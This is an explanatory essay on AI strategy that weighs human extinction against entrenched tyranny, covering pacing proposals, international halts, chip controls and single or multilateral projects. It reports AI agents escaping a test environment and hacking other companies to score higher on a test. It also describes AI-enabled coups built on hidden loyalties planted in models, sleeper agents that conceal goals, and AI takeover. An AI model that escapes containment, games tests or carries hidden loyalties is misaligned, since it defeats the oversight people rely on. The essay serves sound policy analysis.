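# Weighing extinction risk against entrenched tyranny when choosing AI development strategies

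## The choice and its possible outcomes

Governments and companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) have two permanent disasters to avoid. AI systems might escape human control and kill everyone, or they might obey a few people, who could then gain permanent power over everyone else. A strategy for developing AI has to address both dangers, and some measures against the first make the second more likely.

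Putting all AI development under one authority is the clearest example of the trade-off. *Extreme power concentration*, an overview by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists the possible benefits. A sole developer would have less reason to skimp on safety because it would have no rivals to beat. Fewer people would have access to capabilities that could help someone make a biological weapon. If one country ended up with all the power, the risk of war between great powers would disappear. But the same authority would own the strongest AI in the world, giving it a workforce that does not strike and an army that does not mutiny. Rulers have always needed other people to work and fight for them. This authority might not, so popular opposition would have little leverage over it.

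The same difficulty comes up with capability restraint, the deliberate slowing or halting of work on more capable AI. Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, supports efforts to make restraint possible, because safety research takes time. (Carlsmith works at the AI company Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.) A company can slow down on its own, but an agreement that binds every country needs some means of enforcement, and one of Carlsmith's main worries is that many versions of international restraint tend to concentrate power and centralise AI development.

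The writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues from history in *Two AI Futures to Choose From* that a "Plural" world, in which almost everyone has access to powerful AI, is both safer and freer than a "Singleton" world, with one supremely powerful AI. If that is right, there is no trade-off between extinction risk and tyranny. Some measures also reduce both risks. For example, 80,000 Hours points out that audits for hidden objectives in an AI system make it harder for both people and AI systems to seize power. The choice is hard only when the strategy with less extinction risk carries more risk of tyranny.

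### Four outcomes

*Extinction* means the death of all humans with no successors whose lives carry on what we value. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, notes that our species evolving or altering itself into something else need not be a catastrophe and might be very desirable. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, argues that replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe either, provided the AIs have the intelligence and capacity for feeling that made humans matter. But it would still be extinction if all humans died and left a world of intelligent machines that felt nothing, where nothing had a life of any worth.

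*Entrenched tyranny* is rule by one person or a small group, unchecked by anyone else, that lasts for centuries or permanently. The maximum size of the group is a matter of convention; *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous nonplus (2026), sets it at fewer than 25 people controlling the future. Entrenched tyranny is a possible end state of *power concentration*, the process by which control over society passes to a few people, which can also stop early or reverse. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, by Stead and Hobbs, divides the extreme version into three parts: AI enables a person or group to acquire power, they use it to disempower the majority, and the disempowerment becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest it. A coup that achieves the first two but collapses before the third is not an entrenched tyranny, though it is still a calamity.

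In an *AI takeover*, AI systems rather than people gain lasting control over the future. Humans may or may not survive it. In a *free future*, civilisation survives and power stays divided, so that no person or clique holds all of it. There can still be poverty, stupid wars and bad governments.

### Cases that test the definitions

An AI takeover that leaves people alive is neither extinction nor tyranny, because humanity survives and no human ruler is in charge. People might live comfortably under the machines, or they might live as livestock do. Whether they would fare better under human or AI rulers is a question about how bad tyranny would be. A takeover is also an extinction if it kills everyone and leaves nothing of value behind.

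Suppose a dictator uses AI to conquer the world and the regime falls after 80 years. Several generations have lived under it, and it may have killed millions, but it is not an entrenched tyranny because it did not last for centuries. If power ends up divided again, the outcome counts as a free future, despite its dreadful beginning.

Nobody alive in the tenth year of such a regime could know this. Greaves's thought experiment "Secret lock-in" describes the reverse case. A totalitarian dictatorship takes over, a resistance forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. In fact AI has already made the regime permanent, and only its inner core knows. Whether a dictatorship is entrenched therefore depends partly on what happens later, and anyone judging early can only estimate probabilities. So a "20% risk of tyranny" has to mean a 20% chance that a tyranny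 takes hold *and* lasts, which is much less likely than a coup. How long such a regime or its values would last is a separate problem.

A benevolent autocrat counts as a tyrant here because the definition depends on whether anyone can check the ruler. The ruler's kindness or cruelty affects how much the outcome is worth, which has to be measured separately. Under a kind ruler, the subjects might be rich, healthy and even free to complain, since a ruler with nothing to fear has less reason to censor or torture. 80,000 Hours grants these possibilities but doesn't find them very persuasive, and it lists problems that would remain even under a kind ruler: almost nobody would have a say in decisions that shape their lives, a narrower set of values would shape the future, and the ruler's moral mistakes might never be discovered, much as if the blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become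 permanent policy.

The most difficult case is a loss of human influence that nobody plans and that puts no ruler in power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes this case, starting from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to run. Workers spend their wages, so businesses profit by producing what they want. States need taxpayers, soldiers and willing citizens. Even autocracies have had to educate their people, and the paper counts this among the forces that turned South Korea and Taiwan into democracies.

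Once AI does the work better and more cheaply, firms and states no longer depend on human workers, and people can lose influence without any AI system betraying them. A firm that insists on close human oversight loses to a firm that does not. A state that lives off taxes on AI profits has little incentive to represent its voters. People might try to use the state to protect their place in the economy, but the companies that gain from replacing them can spend their growing wealth on influencing policy and public opinion.

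Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment from the more extreme *absolute* disempowerment. In the relative form, people may be richer than today, but their share in decisions shrinks towards nothing. In the absolute form, AI-run activity outbids people for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to meet basic needs, and extinction could follow. Kulveit and colleagues consider permanent disempowerment an existential catastrophe even if living standards hold up, because humanity would have lost the ability to direct resources towards its own ends.

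Gradual disempowerment is plainly not a tyranny, since nobody rules. If AI systems end up with lasting control, it is an AI takeover, because that term is defined by who has control, regardless of how they got it. But in some versions, competition drives events and no AI system directs it, so it is hard to say that anything has control. That makes gradual disempowerment a borderline case. It is also an inconvenient one, because competition is supposed to protect people from a tyrant.

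### One label for two catastrophes

Much of the literature treats extinction and lasting tyranny as forms of existential risk. Bostrom defines an existential risk as one that threatens either to wipe out Earth's intelligent life prematurely or to permanently ruin most of its prospects for a good future. The reason for grouping the two comes from an argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit, which Bostrom quotes. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the bigger difference was between the second and the third, rather than between the first and the second as most people think, because only the third cancels everything that would have come afterwards. Bostrom calculates that if a billion people can live on Earth at a time, for a billion years, the future holds at least 10<sup>16</sup> (ten million billion) lives. On this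 view, extinction is bad mostly because that future is lost, so a regime that keeps everyone alive but squanders the future could cause much the same loss.

Bostrom accordingly lists four classes of existential risk. The first is extinction. In the second, permanent stagnation, humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, which means close to the greatest productive power and control over nature it could attain. In the third, flawed realization, humanity reaches maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed". In the fourth, subsequent ruination, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently. A lasting tyranny could belong to the second class or the third, depending on whether it blocks new technology or misuses it. Bostrom also warns in a note that global control strong enough to prevent catastrophe by monitoring everyone would,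 without adequate safeguards, create its own risk of a totalitarian regime.

In *The precipice*, Toby Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by what gets locked in, or becomes practically impossible to change: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives in a terrible form "with little or no value". According to the EA Forum's entry on the subject, Ord divides dystopias by how many of the people living in them want them. Tyranny is the standard example of an *enforced* dystopia, which only some people want. Gradual disempowerment looks more like an *undesired* dystopia, which nobody wants but which persists because people cannot coordinate to escape it.

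Extinction and entrenched tyranny are still both called existential risks. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a recent textbook chapter, names permanent disempowerment, an unremovable totalitarian regime and human extinction in one sentence as examples of existential risk from AI. The shared label is reasonable for drawing attention to irreversible disasters, but it is little help in choosing between them.

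Greaves broadly counts as an existential catastrophe any event that is close to as bad as premature extinction, *or worse*. In the more formal versions, the event must destroy more than some large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She suggests that 90% would work as the fraction, but that 50% would also be reasonable. At 50%, with the loss measured against a free future, a tyranny that preserved 40% of the value would be an existential catastrophe, and so would a tyranny far worse than everyone being dead. These two tyrannies call for opposite decisions when avoiding tyranny means accepting a higher risk of extinction.

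Bostrom's own rule of thumb, "maxipok", has the same limitation. The rule is to maximise the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe, so a percentage point of extinction risk and a percentage point of permanent tyranny risk count the same. Bostrom does not claim that the two outcomes are equally bad. He calls the classes other than extinction "of comparable seriousness", and allows that one existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one. Ord's definition has a different problem. He defines an unrecoverable dystopia as having low value, so a tyranny with a fair amount of value left would not count as one, and we cannot use the term to find out how much value a tyranny would have.

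### Central and Several

Suppose there are two strategies for developing advanced AI. Under *Central*, a single controlled project develops it. Under *Several*, multiple projects compete.

| Strategy | Extinction | Entrenched tyranny | Free future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 5% | 20% | 75% |
| Several | 12% | 8% | 80% |

These numbers are invented. They don't come from any forecast or study, and they are not evidence that a central project would be safer. They describe a situation in which neither strategy is better on both counts, and later sections apply different theories to them. The example also simplifies the possible outcomes: a takeover that kills everyone counts as extinction, but there is no column for takeovers that spare humanity or for gradual disempowerment.

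Carlsmith also uses made-up figures to model a race between two countries. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Even in this model, the extinction risks alone do not determine what to do, because each country also cares about who runs the world if humanity survives.

Bostrom takes a probability such as Central's 5% chance of extinction to be, roughly, the degree of confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the evidence now available. It is not the share of past attempts that ended in extinction. He gives the example of an empty cave. If you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there, the cave is unsafe for you in the sense that matters for your decision.

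*Expected value* is the average value of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A ticket with a one in four chance of winning $200, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of $50. This figure is useful for comparing the ticket with others, although the ticket never pays $50. The same method can compare strategies for AI if each outcome has a numerical value.

Two of those numbers are set by convention, because the scale needs two fixed points. Extinction gets 0 and a free future gets 1. The 0 does not mean that extinction is neutral or harmless. The third number, the *relative value of tyranny* or *v*, is where entrenched tyranny falls on this scale. The expected value of a strategy is then the probability of tyranny multiplied by *v*, plus the probability of a free future. Extinction adds nothing to this sum, but a higher probability of extinction lowers the combined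 probability of the other two outcomes. The comparison by expected value finds the *v* at which the two strategies are equally good.

Someone who thinks that *v* is 0.5 would regard certain tyranny as exactly as good as a coin toss between extinction and a free future. At 0.9, tyranny is nearly as good as freedom, as it might be under a wise and gentle autocrat. At 0, it is as bad as extinction. A negative *v* means that tyranny is worse than extinction, and at −1 it is as far below extinction as a free future is above it. Because tyrants can be anything from benevolent to sadistic, the *v* used in the calculation has to be an average over the possible rulers, weighted by how likely each is to take power.

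## What the main AI strategies do to each risk

Central and Several differ only in the number of projects. Real proposals also differ in who may stop a project and what powers those people would need, which matters at least as much for both risks. A regulator that reads safety reports adds little to the powers of a modern state, but an authority that can shut down any data centre on Earth would have a new kind of power.

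### Several projects under a national regulator

The trade-off is mildest when one government regulates competing companies. In the version Carlsmith describes, a company would have to submit a safety case before taking a dangerous step, such as training a much more capable model. The safety case is a documented argument that the step is safe enough, and officials with no part in the AI race would approve or refuse it. They would keep each company's secrets, so the companies could go on competing.

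Requiring a regulator's approval for AI systems lowers extinction risk because a careful company no longer falls behind a careless one. The risk of tyranny should rise very little, because the regulator can approve AI systems without owning any. The US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft but doesn't build them, and the country can still have more than one aircraft maker. Officials could abuse the power to refuse approval, but governments already have that power over most new technologies.

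Safety rules won't necessarily stop a company's leaders from seizing power. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, ranking AI companies just after authoritarian governments as a source of risk. These companies run the data centres, know best how to use the models, and in some cases could influence hundreds of millions of users. A national regulator also has no authority abroad.

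### A race between rival states

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would do most intellectual tasks at least as well as the most competent humans, and superintelligence, which is far more capable, might follow soon after. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race between the United States and China to reach AGI first carries three dangers. The country that starts the race may lose it, the race may set off a war, and the competitors may skimp on safety and lose control of their AI, which could endanger human survival.

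AI could lead to war partly because automated weapons leave less time to think in a crisis. A state that fears it is falling behind may also let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating that decision. AI capabilities are also harder to measure than missiles, which satellites can count, so both sides may think they would win. A state might also fear that its rival's AI will soon be able to find its missile submarines. Rendall and colleagues note that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such methods, but even an unfounded fear could make a government quick to attack.

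A race can end with a winner, and a state with a decisive lead in superintelligence might dominate all the others. Having at least two competing projects therefore may not prevent tyranny. Naam's case for a world of many powerful AIs applies to a race only as long as the competitors stay roughly level.

Whether rivals can avoid racing depends on their incentives. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Carlsmith doubts that countries are in the same position. In the made-up model described earlier, you should rush if your rival does, since extinction is less likely if you win. But if your rival holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, and the chance to run the world may not be worth the extra 40 percentage points.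 Each side then wants to do what the other does, which game theorists call a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, mutual restraint can hold without outside enforcement if each side expects it of the other.

It fails if one side thinks the danger is imaginary, or wants to win enough to accept the danger. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" They also think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American rush could start the race it was meant to win.

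### An international halt

A treaty could stop all AI developers at once. Carlsmith cites a proposal by Scher and colleagues (2025) for an agreement to halt further progress, which would include both the United States and China. The main purpose of a halt is to gain time for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably do what people intend.

Carlsmith also calculates how much a year of delay must reduce the risk from misaligned AI to be worthwhile. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so the average person has a 0.75% chance of dying during that year. Carlsmith puts the risk of existential catastrophe from causes other than AI, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, at 0.1% a year, or about 10% over a century. Assuming safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks, another year of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned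 AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

The range is wide because it covers both the loss to civilisation from waiting and the loss to people alive today. If a year of research cut the AI risk from 10% to 9.5% (invented figures), the half point gained would be more than the 0.1 points that civilisation loses by waiting, but less than the 0.75 points that the average living person loses. Carlsmith gives great weight to future generations and thinks the gain would easily justify waiting at least a few years, though perhaps not decades. The case for delay weakens if the background dangers grow in the meantime, for instance because AI helps more people make biological weapons.

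This calculation leaves out the risk of tyranny because it assumes an ideal halt, which works everywhere, starts and stops for good reasons, and has no side effects. A real halt needs enforcement, which can raise the risk of tyranny even as it lowers the risk of extinction.

Rival states would find it hard to copy the obvious model, a national regulator. Suppose the United States asks an international body to approve a new model, and the safety case contains its most valuable algorithms. If some inspectors might be working for China, American officials will assume the algorithms have leaked, possibly to a secret Chinese project. The countries could refuse to approve anything, but then there would be no route to safe advanced AI, and fewer countries would want to sign. They could pool their secrets, but the leading country would have to give up its lead. Or one country could impose the rules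 on everyone else while approving its own projects. With pooling or imposition, the body that approves AI tends to end up owning it. Carlsmith hopes AI-assisted checks or more neutral inspectors might help, but has no worked-out solution.

Chips are relatively easy to control, because a few companies, such as ASML in the Netherlands and TSMC in Taiwan, dominate the supply chain for the most advanced ones, and large data centres are hard to hide. Algorithms are much harder to control. Carlsmith uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, an outlaw project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would catch up with a paused leader in a little over two years. A project with a hundredth would take about four and a half years. A halt might slow algorithmic progress by leaving researchers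 with fewer chips for experiments, but automated research might speed it up.

Making sure that nobody is secretly improving algorithms would require watching researchers and computers all over the world. Carlsmith finds such surveillance much more frightening than chip controls, and expects chip controls alone could hold off the most dangerous AI for at least a few years. But a halt lasting decades might be impossible without the surveillance.

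Chip controls also have critics, who argue that a strict regime could itself create a permanent authoritarian society. Supporters compare AI chips to uranium, which governments control without oppressing the public, but uranium in large quantities has only two main uses, bombs and electricity, so a government can track it and ignore what people do with the electricity. AI chips have many legitimate uses, and no known technical method blocks only the dangerous ones and keeps the rest private. An authority strict enough to stop every dangerous project would have to inspect a great deal of ordinary computing, and it would control a resource that the whole economy needed. A leader who wanted to stay in power could use this authority to spy on opponents and cut off their access to chips, and the danger is greater when democracies are already weakening. The critics' objection is weaker against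 milder controls, so they can still accept export controls or checks on who buys chips.

At first, the authority enforcing a halt might have to watch only the owners of the very largest data centres. But if algorithms keep improving at the rate above, then after four and a half years a project could do the same dangerous work with a hundredth of the chips. The rules would then have to cover much smaller users, and an authority that started with modest powers may need stronger ones to keep the halt effective.

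Restraint can also reduce the risk of tyranny. Unrestrained development can put a company or a government in a position to seize power, and a slower pace gives societies time to rebuild their checks and balances around AI. Even a country that doesn't worry about losing control of AI might sign an agreement to keep a rival from gaining military supremacy. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight between independent bodies, requiring transparency, and setting expiry dates so that the institutions enforcing restraint can't entrench themselves. These safeguards would help most while someone outside the authority could still enforce them. An expiry date would do little to stop a ruler who already controls the chips and the army. Carlsmith concedes that the distribution of power can get worse during a pause, whereas technical research is unlikely to go backwards.

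Restraint may also help existing autocracies. If democracies regulate their companies and other countries do not, the democracies may lose their lead. In theory, a treaty could hold every country at its current level, but it might give the followers time to catch up, and inspections might reveal the leader's methods to them. In the worst case, an authoritarian state could gain permanent military and economic dominance. Carlsmith thinks AI safety advocates have been too unwilling to admit this trade-off, perhaps because they doubt that permanent authoritarianism could be nearly as bad as extinction, or that anyone could control a superintelligence.

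### Mutual deterrence by sabotage

Countries might restrain each other without a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), as Carlsmith summarises them, hope that states will hold back from dangerous AI projects because rivals can sabotage those projects. This could reduce both risks, since the targets would include reckless projects and any project about to give one country control of the world. The arrangement would need no central authority and could grow out of the existing rivalry between states.

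Carlsmith considers deterrence through threats of sabotage dangerously unstable, since it stops working once a country learns to defend its project. Attacks on data centres could also lead to the great-power war that Rendall and colleagues fear. Even if deterrence keeps any one state from ruling the others, it would not protect people from their own government, which could use less advanced AI against them without alarming other countries.

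Sabotage could also support a treaty. Countries might build their approved data centres in places that are easy to attack, so that each could destroy the others' if the agreement broke down.

### A coalition of democracies

The "entente" strategy, which Carlsmith quotes from a 2024 essay by Amodei, relies on a lead in AI instead of a balance of power. A group of democracies would secure the chip supply chain, scale up AI quickly and keep key equipment from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain military superiority and share AI's benefits with countries that supported them. Amodei hopes that other states would eventually join by choice, but the limits on their AI development would not be voluntary at first. Anthropic argued similarly in a 2026 paper on competition between the United States and China that democracies must lead in AI and already have a substantial advantage in computing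 power.

A secure lead would let the coalition slow down for safety without being overtaken, and the same controls could hold back careless projects elsewhere. But the coalition has to move fast to get the lead, and its rivals may rush or attack if they expect to be permanently weaker. The effect on extinction risk depends on whether the coalition slows down once it is ahead.

The effect on tyranny is just as mixed. An existing autocracy is less likely to dominate the world, but the coalition might dominate it instead, and a democracy with unbeatable AI weapons may not stay democratic. Carlsmith worries about AI-powered dominance by any one country or coalition, "even a democratic one". Amodei sees some of this danger. According to The Decoder's article *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, his June 2026 essay presents the state as both a legitimate protector and a potential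 instrument of AI-powered tyranny.

The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that risks on this scale extend beyond the coalition's borders. It calls for a body with wider legitimacy that would work with the United Nations and could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This would make the rules less one-sided, but finding inspectors whom every country trusts would again be a problem.

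### A single project

Central is the simplest version of a single project, but such a project could belong to a company, a government or a group of governments. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note by the research organisation Forethought, discusses what would happen if the first project to build AGI became a world government in practice.

The builders of an AGI would have to decide whose instructions it should follow, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. The AGI could then help design better AI, which would design better AI still, in an "intelligence explosion" that quickly leads to superintelligence. With that, the board might be able to automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a rival system. It might choose to share its power, but nobody could force it to. This concentration of power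 is less likely if progress is slow or the project depends on outside suppliers, because other governments would have time to step in.

A private company is the least likely to get that far, because its government has far more force and can monitor the company or take it over. If a company did succeed, its chief executive might become a dictator by bypassing or ignoring the board. A government-led project in a democracy would at least start with institutions designed for political power. But its own state is less likely to stop it, and the remaining check would be threats from other countries, such as to go to war or withhold chipmaking equipment.

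A multilateral project is harder to stop from outside, since it might include the whole chip supply chain and most of the strongest armies. It is also harder for one person to capture, because the other members can resist if one government turns authoritarian. If the project is going to rule the world anyway, Forethought prefers several governments to one because of this internal check. In its note, Forethought does not argue that a multilateral project is the best choice overall.

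Forethought would limit membership to democracies. Going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people multiplies the number with a say by a hundred million, while including all 8 billion would multiply it by only another 80. The note also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people approved of government by a strong leader or by the armed forces, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a multilateral project. Forethought would also make the arrangement temporary, with a binding commitment to renegotiate it, and would fix each country's share of the votes so that no member could gain power by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens.

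80,000 Hours argues that a project without competitors has less reason to hurry, but this holds only if the countries outside it don't start their own. Those countries may fear permanent subjection, and Forethought warns that they might steal the project's models, cut corners on safety or launch military strikes. Forethought therefore recommends giving them a large share of the benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty. Such guarantees would reduce the risks of a desperate rival and of world tyranny, provided the project can't break them later.

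### The dispute over pacing in 2026

Events in 2026 made the choice of strategy an urgent political question. According to Axios, OpenAI revealed on 21 July that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. A week later, AI company employees published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. More than 1,200 people had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz) quotes OpenAI's statement that the world may at some point need to pace AI progress.

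In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed starting to slow AI development. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and Amodei feared that a group of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could do catastrophic damage. Amodei argued that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. Under the proposal, companies would first give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees. AI companies in democracies would then agree, with government help, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, while democratic governments tried to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

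*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in November. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. A much stronger model would be barred from helping to improve its successors for an initial period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, and the government could block training or releases that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions so that they are not arbitrary or secret. The proposal is close to Carlsmith's national regulator, and it leaves several companies in business.

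Amodei still rejects a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". So his concern about tyranny limits how much delay he will accept to reduce the risk of losing control of AI.

The White House side objected to the regulation more than to the slowdown. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump and formerly the administration's "AI czar", told the companies in September that they were free to slow down on their own. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wanted product liability lawsuits to discipline AI companies and opposed requiring government approval. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) adds that he suggested someone had "orchestrated" an Anthropic researcher's resignation, which set off new calls for reform. Sacks also called the November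 plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain, according to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026), a summary of Axios's reporting.

If Sacks is right, safety rules could strengthen the few companies that can afford to comply. That would concentrate power, though it would be far from tyranny. Liability also has a weakness, because a court can't award damages after an extinction. Amodei proposes using both, so that companies that comply with the new rules would still be liable for harm, and states could pass stricter laws. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes and supports this proposal in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, but Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the politics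 to change when Democrats take control of Congress in January.

Safety advocates complained that the plan was too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports most of the measures but estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by only about two months. The AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, thinks safety will take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the project wants to pause AI research now and negotiate an international deal. If China refused and raced ahead, the United States would resume research as slowly as it could without losing the race. The project also takes the danger of an authoritarian victory seriously, but sees it as a reason to negotiate before giving up on a pause.

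Anthropic has promised a 14-day wait of its own as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares this to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the sensible thing is to stop the car. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's attempt to lead the industry on safety also encourages its competitors to race.

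VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that by early December the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all, on the same day, called for strict limits. But there was no agreed way to set or enforce a pace for AI development. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, warns that if nobody works out the details in advance, policymakers will rush into a flawed version of pacing. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends that the United States use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. This preparation would keep an international slowdown possible without committing anyone to it.

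### The likely direction of each risk

The table compares each strategy with loosely regulated competition between companies in several countries. The directions of effect are judgements based on the arguments above, and "disputed" marks those where authors disagree or see effects in both directions.

| Strategy | Extinction risk | Risk of entrenched tyranny | Main point of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
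| Several projects under national regulation, including pacing | Lower; size disputed | Little change, unless an autocracy takes the lead | Amodei thinks good choices can make the risks very small; Lifland thinks safety probably needs an international deal |
| Race between rival states | Higher | Higher if one side wins outright | Axios compares the companies' race to a prisoner's dilemma; Carlsmith thinks rival states may be able to hold back together |
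| International halt | Lower while it holds | Disputed | Critics of chip controls fear a permanent authoritarian regime; Carlsmith thinks time and good design might protect checks and balances |
| Mutual deterrence by sabotage | Disputed | Lower between states, little change within them | Hendrycks and colleagues see a source of restraint; Carlsmith fears instability |
| Coalition of democracies | Disputed | Disputed | Anthropic wants democracies to lead; Toda Peace Institute wants authority beyond any one coalition |
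| Single national project | Disputed: less domestic racing, but rivals may rush or attack | Higher | 80,000 Hours lists safety benefits; Forethought warns of drastic action by outsiders |
| Single multilateral project | Disputed, for the same reasons | Higher, but probably less so than with a national project | Forethought sees protection in having several governments; Carlsmith worries about any centralised project |

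## How likely each outcome is thought to be

Choosing a strategy requires knowing how large each risk is, as well as whether the strategy raises or lowers it, because doubling a tiny risk may matter less than slightly reducing a large one. Nobody can estimate these risks by counting past cases, since humans have never gone extinct and no dictator has ruled the whole world. The available figures are judgements, and their worth depends on who made them and what question they were answering.

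### How a few people could take control

In a November 2026 post for Forethought's newsletter, nonplus estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future, assuming superintelligence arrives this century and researchers solve alignment. The estimate comes partly from intuition and partly from a simple model whose inputs are intuitive estimates of narrower questions. The ranges around it are wide.

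Heads of government account for most of this 23%. In the two likeliest scenarios, an autocratic state pulls ahead of its democratic rivals, or an elected leader joins forces with a top AI company. Routes led by the head of an AI company add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could notice and intervene. A democratic leader who works with the company removes that obstacle. An autocrat has already overcome most opposition at home and mainly needs to win abroad.

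Today any ruler depends on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to support a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways advanced AI could remove this check. The most straightforward is for office-holders to replace their staff with AI systems that obey only them. A head of state might insist that military robots put his or her orders first, even when they are illegal, and a country competing with others might rush the robots into service without proper safeguards. Even without robots, loyal AI in the civil service could help with surveillance, censorship and propaganda.

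AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. A company's chief executive might order the AI systems that do its research to build a secret allegiance into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors. An army might eventually buy robots that ran on these models and passed every security test. Inspectors whose own technology was far behind the company's would struggle to find such a loyalty. As a proof of concept, researchers have already built "sleeper agents", AI models that hide their true goals until they can act on them.

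A small group might instead keep the most capable systems to itself. Davidson and colleagues estimate that in 2030 the largest AI company could run between a million and 10 billion copies of an AI that used computing power as efficiently as the human brain. The range is wide because estimates of the brain's computing power differ by a factor of 10,000. With exclusive use of these copies, a few executives or officials could design weapons or hack into a country's military robots without employing anyone who might expose them. They might not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the other forces from intervening.

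A coup in one country would lead to world tyranny only if that country could dominate the rest, which Davidson and colleagues think a large lead in AI might allow. They think the risk is serious even with several AI projects, but significantly higher with only one. They make no claim about how many leaders would attempt a coup, and believe that countermeasures could make the risk very low. They advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, which supporters of Central would say it is.

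A tyranny might arise without a coup, and it would be hard to say in which year the country stopped being a democracy. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar describes a future in which elections continue and the candidate who offers the nicest handouts wins. Voters are getting richer and don't object, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people read and believe.

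Hadshar works at Forethought, which also published the coup analysis and the 23% estimate, so the three assessments are not independent. The forum post *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* gives a much higher figure, a probability of over 50% that stable autocracy is the default outcome of the current course. However, the default outcome assumes that nobody changes course, and people may do so.

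### Extinction and loss of control

Many discussions of extinction risk rely on a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. In it, 1,321 respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Their median estimate was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is higher because some respondents gave very high figures. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of consequences as serious as extinction.

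Some of the more recent warnings are starker. Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026) relays a September BBC report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher, put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. In the same week, Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) quoted the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, which could mean 3% or 30%. In November, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (2026) reported a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. This doesn't show how high they think the risk is either, since someone who puts it at 2% might still want to slow down.

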